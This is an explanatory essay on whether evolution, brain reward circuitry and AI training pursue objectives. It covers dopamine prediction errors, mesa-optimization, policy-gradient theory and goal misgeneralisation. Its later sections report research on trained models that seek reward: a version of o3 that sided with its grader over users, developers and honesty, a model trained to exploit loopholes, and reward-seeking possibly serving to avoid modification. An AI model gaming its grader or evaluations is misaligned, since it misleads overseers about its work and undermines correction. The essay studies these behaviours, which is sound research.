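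Metz and Geritz say that models with an optimisation principle are "exceedingly rare" among realistic ones. Gyllenberg and colleagues call them "highly nongeneric", which roughly means that they depend on a special coincidence in the model. Metz and colleagues believe that optimisation principles are common in published work only because biologists, knowingly or not, build models that produce them. These are judgements about models, not counts of real populations, but the strictness of the two conditions supports them.

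Cases where evolution simply maximises a familiar quantity, such as the number of offspring in a lifetime, are rarer still. According to Metz and colleagues, this can happen if crowding harms only the young, the evolving trait matters only later in life, and the environment settles to a constant state.

A model can also come close to having an optimisation principle. Metz and Geritz show that if a model's invasion fitnesses are close enough to those of a model with an optimisation principle, evolution still moves towards the neighbourhood of a peak. Some types may coexist along the way, but not permanently. So the rarity of exact optimisation principles doesn't show that approximate ones are equally rare.

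Optimisation can still be useful for predicting traits. At an end point of evolution, no feasible type has a higher invasion fitness than the residents in the environment they have created. A biologist who measures that environment can therefore often predict the residents' traits by working out which traits would do best there. Gyllenberg and colleagues think this is why such predictions usually succeed. It may also be why Barlow could predict the size of insects' eye lenses without a theory of how populations evolve. But the method does little to help predict how fish will evolve under new fishing rules, because the fish and their environment will change together.

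These results make it hard to name one quantity that natural selection always maximises. In the nesting birds, selection maximises the number of young a bird can raise, while in the disease strains it sometimes maximises a combination of infection and death rates and sometimes maximises nothing. This fits Sotala's claim that fitness is a measure rather than a target.

Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle and asking instead under what conditions selection maximises fitness. Some traits come close to the best that is feasible, and if the conditions for this are rare, those traits are clues that such conditions held in the past. For example, if an animal's foraging is close to optimal, biologists can test whether its ancestors lived in a stable environment for long enough and whether their genes allowed selection to reach that optimum.

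## Does the brain's reward circuitry have a target?

No earlier selection process produced natural selection, so the selected-effects account gives it no function. The brain's reward circuitry is also an optimizing process, because it repeatedly adjusts an animal's behaviour based on results, but natural selection shaped it. Animals inherit the genes that build it from ancestors that it helped to survive and reproduce. On this account, the circuitry can therefore have a function and can fail to perform it. Identifying that function is harder, partly because people use "reward" for several different things.

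### Reward, error and learning

Animals find some outcomes, such as a sweet taste, or water when they are thirsty, rewarding without learning to. Psychologists call these primary rewards. A light that regularly comes before juice can become a secondary reward, but only through learning. Psychologists also distinguish rewards, which are objects or events, from the reward signals that nerve cells produce, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The signals always arise inside the animal, and the same food produces a stronger one when the animal is hungry.

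The leading theory of what the brain does with rewards comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for computers in the early 1980s. The learner predicts how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects its predictions as it goes along. Its error at each step is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *s*′ is the next one and *r* is the reward that arrives between them. *V* is the predicted total of future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error, δ, is positive when things go better than predicted. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to *V*(*s*).

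Suppose that a light comes on, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and the trial ends. Let γ be 0.9, let the fraction be a half, and let every prediction start at 0. On the first trial, the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the predicted value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1, and the juice no longer produces an error. The light now produces one, provided that the animal can't tell when it will come on and so predicts almost nothing beforehand. That error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

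In these terms, innate circuits supply *r*, some other part of the brain has to compute δ, and learning consists of changes to *V* and behaviour. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that many dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal δ. These cells release the chemical dopamine onto other parts of the brain.

The evidence came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys that had to touch a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey received a drop of fruit juice. After several days of training, the light triggered the burst and the juice had no effect. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level exactly when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. The burst, the lack of response and the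 dip occur where the formula gives 0.9, 0 and −1 respectively. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to rewards in this way.

A match of this kind doesn't show that dopamine causes learning. Better evidence comes from an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that then always accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe a 2013 experiment in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially supplied the missing error by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about the added cue.

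### What does dopamine report?

Few researchers still think that all dopamine neurons encode the same quantity. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that the neurons behave differently depending on which part of the brain they project to, and that the classic prediction-error pattern is clearest in those that reach the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Even there, dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, which seems odd for a prediction error because an expected reward should produce none. Some researchers think these ramps signal motivation, but Samuel Gershman showed in 2014 that the prediction-error formula can produce them if predicted value rises steeply enough near the goal.

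Other findings are harder to explain if dopamine signals only errors in predicting reward. Dopamine seems to matter when animals learn that one neutral event predicts another, even without a reward, and dopamine neurons can respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of equal value. Some researchers therefore propose that dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction. Others propose that it marks events as worth noticing, or that it helps animals work out what causes what.

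Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues defend a causal theory called ANCCR. On their view, an animal that gets a reward looks back to see which events came before it, instead of constantly predicting what comes next. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, including Namboodiri, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirsty mice were trained to expect sugar water after a tone. Some mice waited about a minute between trials and got 50 trials a day, while others waited about ten minutes and got six. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed only 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, even though the second had about a tenth as many trials.

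This result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each trial corrects the prediction by a fixed fraction of the error. Defenders could let the fraction grow with the time between rewards, but of the two theories, only the backward-looking one gave a reason to expect that.

The evidence for prediction errors has also grown. According to *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues showed that dopamine tracks prediction errors when an animal's beliefs about its task are taken into account. After mice had learned that a cue predicted reward, the researchers gave them extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without a cue weakened the mice's response to the original cue more than extra rewards that followed a different cue, which seemed to count against ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies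 that mice may treat the two cues as similar, in which case a reward after either cue helps preserve what they learned about both.

The most direct support comes from a circuit in mice. Naoshige Uchida's group stimulated cells in the nucleus accumbens that respond more strongly as an animal learns to expect reward. This produced a burst and then a dip in the activity of dopamine neurons, even in untrained mice. In effect, the neurons subtracted the recent prediction from the present one, as the formula requires. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that the dip was slightly larger than the burst, so steady stimulation left the neurons below their normal level of activity. The formula also gives a value below zero when the prediction stays at 1, since 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1.

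Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes Namboodiri as saying that the finding doesn't "totally rule out" his theory, which also involves comparing the present state with the previous one. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning works this way. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference theory considerably or abandon it. Improvement looks more likely, because the circuit computes roughly the right quantity and most rival proposals include some kind of prediction error.

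Settling this dispute would show what dopamine neurons signal, but not why juice is rewarding. In Uchida's experiments, the researchers replaced water with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, and the mice's brains learned from it much as they would have from water. So the learning process works with whatever reward it receives. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

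### Four candidates for the function

The reward circuitry could have at least four functions: signalling errors, reinforcing useful behaviour, keeping the body in balance and raising fitness. On the selected-effects account these are compatible, because they can all lie on one causal chain. For example, an error signal strengthens an animal's habit of going to a waterhole, and the habit prevents dehydration, so the animal can leave more offspring.

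As with the heart, we can look for the most immediate effect that each part is supposed to produce. Suppose an animal's dopamine neurons signal every error correctly, but the cells that receive the signal never change. The animal learns nothing, and the fault lies with the receiving cells. So if the prediction-error theory is right, "signalling errors" is a good description of the dopamine neurons' function. But the circuitry as a whole has failed, so its function must include changing behaviour.

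The brain's reward circuitry can't simply be for reducing prediction errors. A rat starving in a bare cage would have no prediction errors if it correctly predicted that no food would ever come.

Keeping the body in balance is a more serious candidate. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours theories of this kind because they trace goals to an organism's need to keep vital quantities, such as water and temperature, within safe limits. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it brings the body closer to its ideal state:

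*r* = distance from the ideal before − distance afterwards

If an animal is 5 units short of water, drinking 2 units gives a reward of 5 − 3 = 2. If it is only 1 unit short, drinking 2 leaves it with 1 unit too much, and the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. This explains why water stops being rewarding once thirst has gone.

But much of what animals find rewarding restores no such balance. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and even crossed electrified grids to do so. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Clark Hull's theory of drives, which dominated psychology in the 1940s, has trouble explaining this behavior. It would have to treat exploring as rewarding because animals had learned to associate it with food or safety. Yet children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an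 association, and animals keep exploring when it leads to nothing else, whereas rewards learned by association normally lose their effect. A need for novelty could be added to the list of things the body keeps in balance, but a theory that adds a need for every reward no longer explains why anything is rewarding.

Raising fitness, by contrast, is too broad a target. It covers sex, food and curiosity, but hearts and eyelids also raise fitness, so it doesn't tell us what reward circuitry in particular is for. The most informative answer is probably that the circuitry is for reinforcing behaviour that leads to the kinds of outcomes that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce. There are many such kinds, and the brain doesn't have to represent what they have in common.

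Evidence about how the circuitry works today can support this answer but can't prove it, because a selected-effects function depends on evolutionary history. If biologists compared related species and found that each one's innate rewards matched the outcomes that had mattered most to its ancestors, the finding would be better evidence than any recording from a single brain.

### Saccharin and cocaine

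In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats learned to run for a drink sweetened with saccharin, which contains no usable energy. Like the frog that swallows a lead pellet, these rats have a normal system in an unusual environment. Saccharin affects their taste cells as sugar does, the brain treats sweetness as rewarding, and the rats learn how to get more of it. The same process fed the rats' ancestors, because the sweet things they found nearly always contained sugar.

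Cocaine interferes directly with the reward circuitry by blocking the molecular pump that normally clears dopamine away after nerve cells release it. Schultz and colleagues note that this prolongs dopamine's effect on its targets. If dopamine signals prediction errors, cocaine therefore produces the signal that things went better than predicted, whether or not they did.

In 2004 David Redish suggested how this might lead to addiction. In his model, the drug adds an amount *D* to the error that no prediction can cancel, so the error never falls below *D*. If *D* is 0.5 and the learner adds half of each error to its prediction, the predicted value of the drug rises by at least 0.25 with every dose, without limit, whereas the predicted value of juice stops rising once it reaches the juice's real value. The model implies that blocking should never occur with cocaine, since some error always remains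 to learn from. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this on rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur, so the model is too simple as it stands.

Whether or not Redish was right about addiction, selection presumably favoured the pump because it clears dopamine away, and cocaine stops it from doing so. The pump isn't defective, just as a healthy lung isn't defective when it is full of water and can't supply oxygen. Saccharin differs from cocaine in that every part still does its job, but the job no longer brings its usual benefit. This contrast depends on describing functions narrowly. If the whole system's function is to get the animal energy, it fails with saccharin too, though the drink causes the failure.

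Learning may also work normally when the reward is abnormal. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) points out that people addicted to drugs often plan very capably, for example by visiting one doctor after another until one writes a prescription. He suggests that addiction may hijack their choice of goals but leave their ability to pursue goals intact.

### The fittest reward is not fitness

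If natural selection favours animals with high fitness, one might expect it to make fitness itself rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this idea with simulated animals. Each animal learned during its life by a form of temporal-difference learning, using a reward function it had from the start. The researchers defined the best reward function as the one that gave animals the highest average fitness across a range of environments. They then compared thousands of reward functions.

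In one experiment, an animal lived for 75,000 steps in a small world of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness each time it ate and none for drinking, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

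An animal with this reward function was usually hungry, and while hungry it got more reward if it wasn't thirsty. It therefore learned to go back and forth between food and water, although water didn't directly increase its fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. But if the reward for not being thirsty was too large, animals spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

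Singh and colleagues later simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The researchers compared birds rewarded only for eating with birds also rewarded for doing things they hadn't done recently. If a bird had last taken an action in a given place *c* steps ago, the extra reward for repeating it there was proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, so it was half the maximum after 2 steps and nine tenths after 10.

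Birds that found only eating rewarding ate an average of 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5. Birds with the best reward function ate 408.7, and that function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. Rewarding only eating worked so badly because the birds' picture of the world was too simple. They expected worms where they had found them before and could not remember which corridors they had just checked, so they got stuck. Rewarding novelty as well kept them searching.

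The best reward function in such a search can never do worse than one based on fitness, because the fitness-based one is among the candidates. It did better, and Singh and colleagues say that a major role of such rewards is to make up for a learner's limitations, including a short life. They cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who concluded that a creature would do best by valuing only its number of descendants if it understood the world perfectly, but that creatures without that understanding do better if they also value things like food and sex.

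These simulations show what selection could favour, but not what it did favour in any real species. The researchers wrote down a measure of fitness and searched for its maximum, whereas natural selection has no such measure in advance and doesn't reliably find a maximum. Still, the experiments show that reward circuitry need not track fitness just because it evolved by raising fitness, since even a search that scores reward functions only by fitness can settle on one that mostly rewards something else.

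### Functions that an animal learns

Reward can also give new functions to an animal's own behaviour. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked why a state in an animal's brain comes to cause one movement and not another. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a tone sounds. Some state in its brain already indicates the tone, and after training, that state makes the rat press. According to Dretske, learning gave the state this role because it indicates the tone, and the state thereby acquired the function of indicating the tone. The tone triggers each press, but the rat's history of reward explains why the tone has that effect.

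For Dretske, this separates learned behaviour from instinct. A moth may drop to the ground when it hears a bat because hearing bats was useful to its ancestors. What the moth's internal state indicates then explains why moths have this wiring, but it didn't affect how this particular moth got wired. In the rat, what the state indicated did affect the wiring, which is why Dretske thought that only learning lets an individual act for reasons of its own. Garson's account also gives functions to learned behaviour, but it allows instincts to have them too.

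Learned functions can conflict with evolved ones. In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a raccoon they had taught to drop coins into a container for food. It did well with one coin. When it had to deposit two, it began rubbing them together and dipping them into the container without letting go, as raccoons do when they clean shellfish. The rubbing delayed its food but got worse with practice. Dropping the coins had the learned function of bringing food, while rubbing has the evolved function of preparing food for eating. No part of the raccoon was faulty, but it could perform one function only by neglecting the other.

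The accounts of function sometimes disagree about what learned behaviour is for. Schultz and colleagues mention rats that press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, often choosing this over food and sex. On Garson's account, the pressing is for getting stimulation, because stimulation is why it persists. On Millikan's account, the pressing gets a derived function from the machinery that produced it. If that machinery is for reinforcing behaviour that helps rats live and reproduce, then the pressing is also supposed to help them live and reproduce, and it fails to do so.

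### Is there one ultimate objective?

Gershman thinks the search for a single objective behind intelligent behaviour may be misguided. He accepts that intelligence evolved, but thinks this does little to explain how it works. He argues that human beings stand out because they invent new objectives. One of his examples is a man who visited 46,495 pubs to set a record. In another, researchers asked young children to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one that was easy to reach. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children tended to choose pencils they had to jump for.

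Gershman therefore describes an agent that chooses its own goals. Once it has chosen a goal *g*, reaching *g* counts as a reward and it learns in the usual way. To choose between goals, it looks for the largest expected total of future prediction errors, which works out as

*U* = *V* − *V̂*

Here *V* is the reward the agent would get by pursuing the goal, and *V̂* is the reward it currently predicts. If a familiar goal has a value of 0.9 and the agent predicts 0.9, *U* is 0. If a new goal has a value of 0.8 and the agent predicts only 0.3, *U* is 0.5, so the agent chooses the new goal. As the agent masters this goal, its prediction rises toward 0.8 and *U* falls toward 0. This would explain why someone who has solved a maze doesn't keep walking through it.

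Whether Gershman's agent has one objective or many is partly a choice of description. The agent always maximises *U*, so he may seem to have replaced one ultimate objective with another. He calls *U* subjective because it depends on the agent's own predictions, so two agents with the same opportunities can want different things. But he concedes that one can always redescribe such an agent as having a single fixed reward function, by counting its internal state as part of its situation. He prefers his own description because it makes planning easier and seems closer to human psychology.

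Gershman has a stronger case when he denies that a single objective explains what people do from day to day. Even if we know that a man maximises *U*, we can't predict whether he will go to the pub until we know what he has already mastered. The theory is still a proposal. Gershman says that nobody has fully worked it out as a practical algorithm, and that researchers have yet to show that dopamine influences which goals an animal chooses. Even if he is right, reward circuitry could still have an evolved function, which might include equipping animals to find new goals.

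### Does a person aim at reward?

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects desire very closely with reward, but he does not conclude that people are really after a signal in their own brains. That conclusion can seem to follow when researchers say, as they often do, that a learning agent tries to maximise its reward. Alignment researchers debate a similar claim about AI systems trained with rewards.

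According to Schroeder's theory, wanting something for its own sake roughly consists in the brain treating it as a reward. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be safe. When he perceives or learns that she is safe, this contributes to the reward signal that drives learning in his brain. Schroeder thinks the father's desire consists in this, and that pleasure at her safety and efforts to protect her are normal effects of the desire. The father still wants his daughter's safety, not the signal, because her safety is what his brain treats as a reward.

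The theory has an advantage over the view that wanting something just means being disposed to pursue it, because someone can want it to be sunny tomorrow without being disposed to do anything about the weather. But Schroeder ties desire to a learning system, and a man who suddenly lost the ability to learn from rewards could presumably still want a glass of water. A defender can say that his brain still produces the signal even though it no longer changes anything, but then the defender needs a way to identify the signal other than by its effects. If the defender identifies it by its evolved function, then Swampman, who has no evolutionary history, wants nothing, even if he seems thirsty.

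Suppose somebody offers the father a drug that would make his brain respond as though his daughter were safe when she is in danger. If he wanted the signal itself, he should take the drug, but he would almost certainly refuse. This resembles the case of the two moth breeders, whose aims became clear when breeding for prizes no longer meant breeding for pale wings. His refusal is good evidence about what he wants now, but weaker evidence about what he would want after a few doses. His brain has not yet learned from the drug, whereas the rats that preferred stimulation to food and sex had already experienced it.

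## What do alignment researchers mean by an outer objective?

An AI system may end up pursuing something other than the number its developers used to train it, just as a father can want his daughter to be safe without wanting the reward signal that her safety produces in his brain. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the vocabulary that alignment researchers still use to discuss this.

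Alignment researchers call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. In their terms, the cap has no goal, but it does have a purpose, because somebody optimized it to hold water.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The network it produces might also be an optimizer, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and carries out the best one. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in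 training.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or to look for red things. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, the first kind of agent would go to the door and the second to the furniture. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Hubinger and colleagues also apply this scheme to evolution, treating inclusive fitness as roughly its base objective, but in a footnote they describe the comparison as no more than an evocative analogy.

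Many trained systems may have no mesa-objective, because they act without running a search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore also define a behavioural objective, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve. Even a bottle cap has one, since it perfectly achieves the aim of behaving like a bottle cap. A behavioural objective is only worth mentioning if it helps predict what the system will do next.

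### The formula, the updates and the wish

The phrase "outer objective" can refer to the formula that developers write down, the quantity that training updates actually increase, or what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what the developers wanted from the other two, but treat those two as the same. They define the base objective as the criterion by which the base optimizer selects systems, and elsewhere equate it with the specified loss function. Other researchers equate the formula with what the developers wanted. This comes naturally to anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising some reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that some formula would capture what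 the developers want, not that they have found it.

### An update that follows no function

In ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss, the updates follow the written formula, apart from sampling noise. But Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that the updates in policy-gradient methods can fail to do so. These are a popular family of reinforcement-learning methods for systems that choose each action with some probability. Developers often say the aim is to maximise a discounted total, in which a reward that arrives *t* steps into the task counts for γ^*t* of its full value.

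The correct gradient of this total discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the action's whole contribution by γ^*t*, so that later decisions count for less. Most programs leave out the second factor. Omitting it is tempting because, with γ at 0.99, a decision 500 steps into a game would otherwise get less than 1 per cent of the weight of the opening move. Nota and Thomas proved that the simplified update need not be the gradient of any function.

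Their counterexample has two decisions. At the first, the agent carries on with probability *p*, and otherwise the task ends. If it carries on, it earns a reward of 1 with probability *q*. The discounted total is therefore γ*pq*. If an update follows the slope of some function, adding up slope times distance along a route gives the rise in that function, so every route between the same two points must give the same answer. Let γ be 0.5, and raise both *p* and *q* from 0.2 to 0.8. For the simplified update the sums are

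raising *p* first: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.54

raising *q* first: (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.36

No function can rise by both amounts. With the missing factor restored, both routes give 0.30, which is how much the discounted total rises.

In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the simplified update leads to the worst possible result. An agent chooses twice between A and B, and has a single weight, so it must choose A with the same probability both times. At the first choice, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A earns 99 in total, and always choosing B loses 99. When γ is 0, only immediate rewards count, so A is better by 2 at the first choice and worse by 4 at the second. The simplified update counts both choices equally, so it pushes the agent towards B until it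 almost always loses 99. The correct gradient would exclude the second choice and push the agent towards A. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, but say that long tasks can produce the same problem with γ at 0.99 or higher.

All eight policy-gradient algorithms in a widely used software library left out the factor. Only one of the eight articles that introduced them pointed this out, and two made false claims about gradients. In October 2026 Nota and Thomas revised their article to clarify the scope of the result. The simplified update is still a gradient in some tasks, including all one-step tasks, so the problem doesn't arise when developers treat a language model's whole answer as a single action. The theorem also doesn't cover every algorithm's complete update, since some of them increase the value of a temporary formula based on a fixed batch of data.

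The result shows that a training process can lack an objective function even though its designers wrote one down, much as natural selection lacks an optimisation principle in many models. It doesn't show that methods that omit the factor fail to produce what their developers want. An update can raise a quantity without moving in the direction that increases it fastest, and these methods often work well, though nobody knows exactly why.

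### Coins, cheese and yellow gems

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles on its way to a coin. Its designers state in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the goal of each level is to collect the coin. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels, giving them 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

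Such an agent still picks up many coins by bumping into them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably if just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to change the result.

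Langosco and colleagues call the reward function the "intended objective", but their experiment shows why the formula and the intention are different things. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the far right. If a programmer had offered 10 points for reaching that position instead of for getting the coin, the agent would have received the same rewards and learned the same behaviour. The written rule also applies to levels with the coin elsewhere, where it favours going for the coin, but its application to those levels had no influence on the agent. It matters because it is evidence of what the designers meant. Their intention makes running past the coin a mistake, just as a moth breeder's intention can single out one of two properties that always occur together.

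In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the line was in the way. They describe this as misgeneralisation only on the condition that the agent was meant to collect lines. Even the written rule doesn't settle whether choosing the gem was a mistake, because it covers only lines that are yellow. Perhaps the programmers had no view about this either, in which case neither choice is the intended one.

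A trained agent can also treat a means as an end. In a maze of keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were useless. The habit of collecting keys fit both the reward formula and the intention behind it during training, and became wasteful only because the supply of keys changed.

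Some developers also describe what they want in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution explaining how it wants its Claude models to act and why. Such a document can cover cases that a formula leaves out, and outsiders can hold the developer to it. But Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, which raises the same problem as the rule about coins. Several motives may lead a model to give good answers to the training questions, and perhaps only one of them is the motive the constitution describes.

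### Does a trained system aim at reward?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a very capable system trained with rewards will try to maximise reward. He thinks it is a mistake to read the reward function as a statement of what the system values. In training, reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. If developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its tendencies to recognise rubbish, approach it and pick it up. The robot doesn't need to know anything about reward for this to happen, and it might end up wanting to put rubbish away.

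On this view, what a system learns depends on the successes it actually has, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this with experiments. Models played games in which a familiar key usually opened a chest, but sometimes they had to switch to another tool. Training on outcomes generally taught them to switch more where switching helped and less where it didn't. On new problems, they closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap between their original rewards and the best achievable ones. But when switching rarely succeeded during training, the models relied on the key more and did worse than with no training. A model's initial habits matter for a related reason, as *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates. A strategy that the model happens to try early gets reinforced, so the model tries it more often and it is reinforced further.

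Turner's argument does not rule out that some systems learn to seek reward. If a model sometimes works out what its grader is looking for and scores well as a result, training will strengthen that way of thinking like any other. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They describe a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. When a user asked one late version for a random odd number, and it saw what looked like a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, it answered 4.

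A single example proves little, and a model whose objective is to please its grader usually behaves like one whose objective is to do the task well. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one programming style and users prefer another. They trained the other copy on the reverse. If the first copy used the first style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second copy in 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A preference for one style alone wouldn't produce a gap, because both copies would share it.

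The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during o3's training, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the developer or an invented EU regulation. When those three conflicted with one another, the gaps stayed close to zero. The researchers also tested honesty with a task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version of o3 was much more affected than the early version by whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit loopholes. That version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

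This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and the effect didn't appear. Both results could be right, because the models and their training differ, but the second is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces a reward-seeker.

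Siding with the grader also doesn't reveal what a model ultimately wants. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward in the current task is only one of several motives that training could favour. So a late version of o3 might fit Turner's description too. Its training could have strengthened a habit of learning what graders like without making it care about the number the training program records.

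### When would training favour reward-seeking?

A system can in principle earn high rewards without thinking about them, by memorising the right action for every situation in training. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of when reward-seeking is likely to replace this. In the model, an AI system can do each task either with a local skill suited to it or by reasoning about what earns reward. Practice improves whichever method the system uses, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as local skills do, adding more kinds of task eventually makes it dominate.

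The conclusion depends heavily on those conditions. The model also assumes that getting better at a task by one method doesn't help with the other, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. A commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so being useful across many tasks doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) replaces some of this guesswork with a method for calculating how much different training pressures contribute to making a trait more or less common, tested on several models and kinds of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Variety helped in the coin game, where moving the coin around taught agents to tell it apart from the end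 of the level. But adding more kinds of task doesn't separate pleasing the grader from doing what the developers wanted if the grader scores every task.

### When the designed function and the selected function conflict

Philosophers would say that a trained system has a designed function, which is what its makers meant it to do. Its behaviour may also have selected functions, which are the effects that explain why training kept or strengthened that behaviour. Natural selection gives hearts only selected functions. Millikan's theory can account for both kinds, because an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended, and a device can derive a function from the intention behind it.

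It is less obvious that training counts as selection, since there is only one set of weights. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) therefore treats a model's possible answers as the population. Each update makes some answers more probable and others less, and the Price equation gives the resulting change in the average of any trait of the answers. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the rest by 0.9, the covariance between the multiplier and agreement is 0.05, so the share of answers that agree rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

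The equation holds for any change in proportions, so it can't show by itself that training gives anything a function. Garson also requires the members of a population to affect one another's use of a shared resource. Possible answers arguably meet this condition, because their probabilities must add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely.

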